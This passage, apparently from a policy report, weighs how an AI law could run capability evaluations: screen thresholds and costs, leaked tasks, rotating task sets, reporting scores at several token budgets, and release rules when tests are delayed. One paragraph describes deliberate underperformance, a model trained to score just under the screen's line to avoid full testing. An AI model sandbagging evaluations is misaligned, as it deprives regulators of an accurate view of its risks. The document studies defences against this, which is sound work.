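The 95% screen cuts the cost by almost two-thirds and the false alarms by three-quarters, but misses about one more model every five or six years. It would barely fit within CAISI's $10 million appropriation, and only if the tests covered hacking alone. Lowering the line costs another $6.4 million a year, which would be enough to double the budget of each full test under the 95% screen. If doubling the budget raised the full test's detection rate from 90% to 95%, the evaluators would miss 0.39 models a year, fewer than with the lower line. Beyond a certain point, better elicitation in the second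 stage prevents more misses than a more cautious first stage.

The table assumes that errors in the two stages are independent. If both stages used leaked tasks, a model that passed the screen by remembering answers would pass the full test the same way, and as many as 1.8 models a year could be wrongly covered despite the screen. The stages should therefore use separate tasks, preferably written by different people.

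Deliberate underperformance is a harder problem. A developer that knew roughly where the screen's line was could train a model to score just under it and avoid the full test. Each year, evaluators could give the full test to three randomly chosen models from the 27 or so that the screen clears, for a total of $1.5 million. The screen would miss a dangerous model only about once every five years, so these tests would rarely find one and would mainly serve as a deterrent. Evaluators could check the screen itself by running it on older models known to be over the line.

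### New tasks on a schedule, and several token budgets

Leaks and stale software do less damage if no task stays in use for long. An evaluator with 100 tasks could replace 25 every three months, so that none stayed in use for more than a year. At the earlier rate, this would take two full-time specialists and cost $700,000 a year. If the same models scored eight points higher on the 25 new tasks than on the old ones, the overall score would rise by two points, and the evaluator could replace some of the new tasks before anyone relied on the result.

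Developers could complain that the test keeps changing and that a rival faced different tasks six months earlier. A law could address this fairly by fixing the level of difficulty and the procedure for replacing tasks, while letting the evaluator choose the tasks.

The evaluator should also report the score at several token budgets, such as 2.5 million, 10 million and 50 million per attempt, which would add almost nothing to the cost of the test. A judge could then see whether the model had reached its limit or run out of tokens. In AISI's illustration, a model that scored 30% with 50 million tokens was gaining about 5.4 points with each doubling of the token budget. If the legal threshold were 35%, one more doubling would probably bring the score above it.

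Reporting scores at several budgets also lets each side cite the one it prefers, so the rule has to name in advance the budget that counts. A projected score should not trigger a duty, since nobody has seen the model perform at that level. A sensible compromise is to spend about $10,000 more on a longer test whenever doubling the budget once more is projected to push the score past the threshold.

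### When there is no valid result

Some models will reach their release date without a valid score. The FDA has two rules for its own delays. The stricter rule, which protects the whole public, keeps a new drug off the market until the agency decides on it, even if the agency misses its target date. The looser rule generally lets a company start testing a drug on people 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, and it applies to a limited number of patients whom doctors are watching.

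An AI law could make the same distinction. If no result arrived within 30 days, the developer could release the model to a small group of vetted users but not to everyone. A general release would need the provisional safeguards suggested earlier if the previous model or the developer's own test results had crossed the threshold. AISI's nine-week pause can guide how long those safeguards should last without an official result. A 60-day limit would have run out just before AISI could resume its riskiest hacking tests, while a 90-day limit would have left almost four weeks for testing.

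The rule should be stricter when the developer causes the delay. A company that withheld its model, supplied only the public version or limited the number of test attempts would be treated as having crossed the threshold until it cooperated, so restricting access would trigger the legal duty instead of avoiding it.

For some risks, such as a loss of human control over AI, no test may yet be good enough to trigger a legal duty. The committee's list of gaps suggests another approach, which is to require safety evidence from the developer before release. The developer would explain why it believed the model was safe, and government staff would look for weaknesses in the argument. This wouldn't give a clear pass or fail, and a company could submit hundreds of pages without settling the question. But it wouldn't depend on a score that nobody could defend, and AISI's record of finding flaws that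 companies had missed suggests that its staff would do this well.
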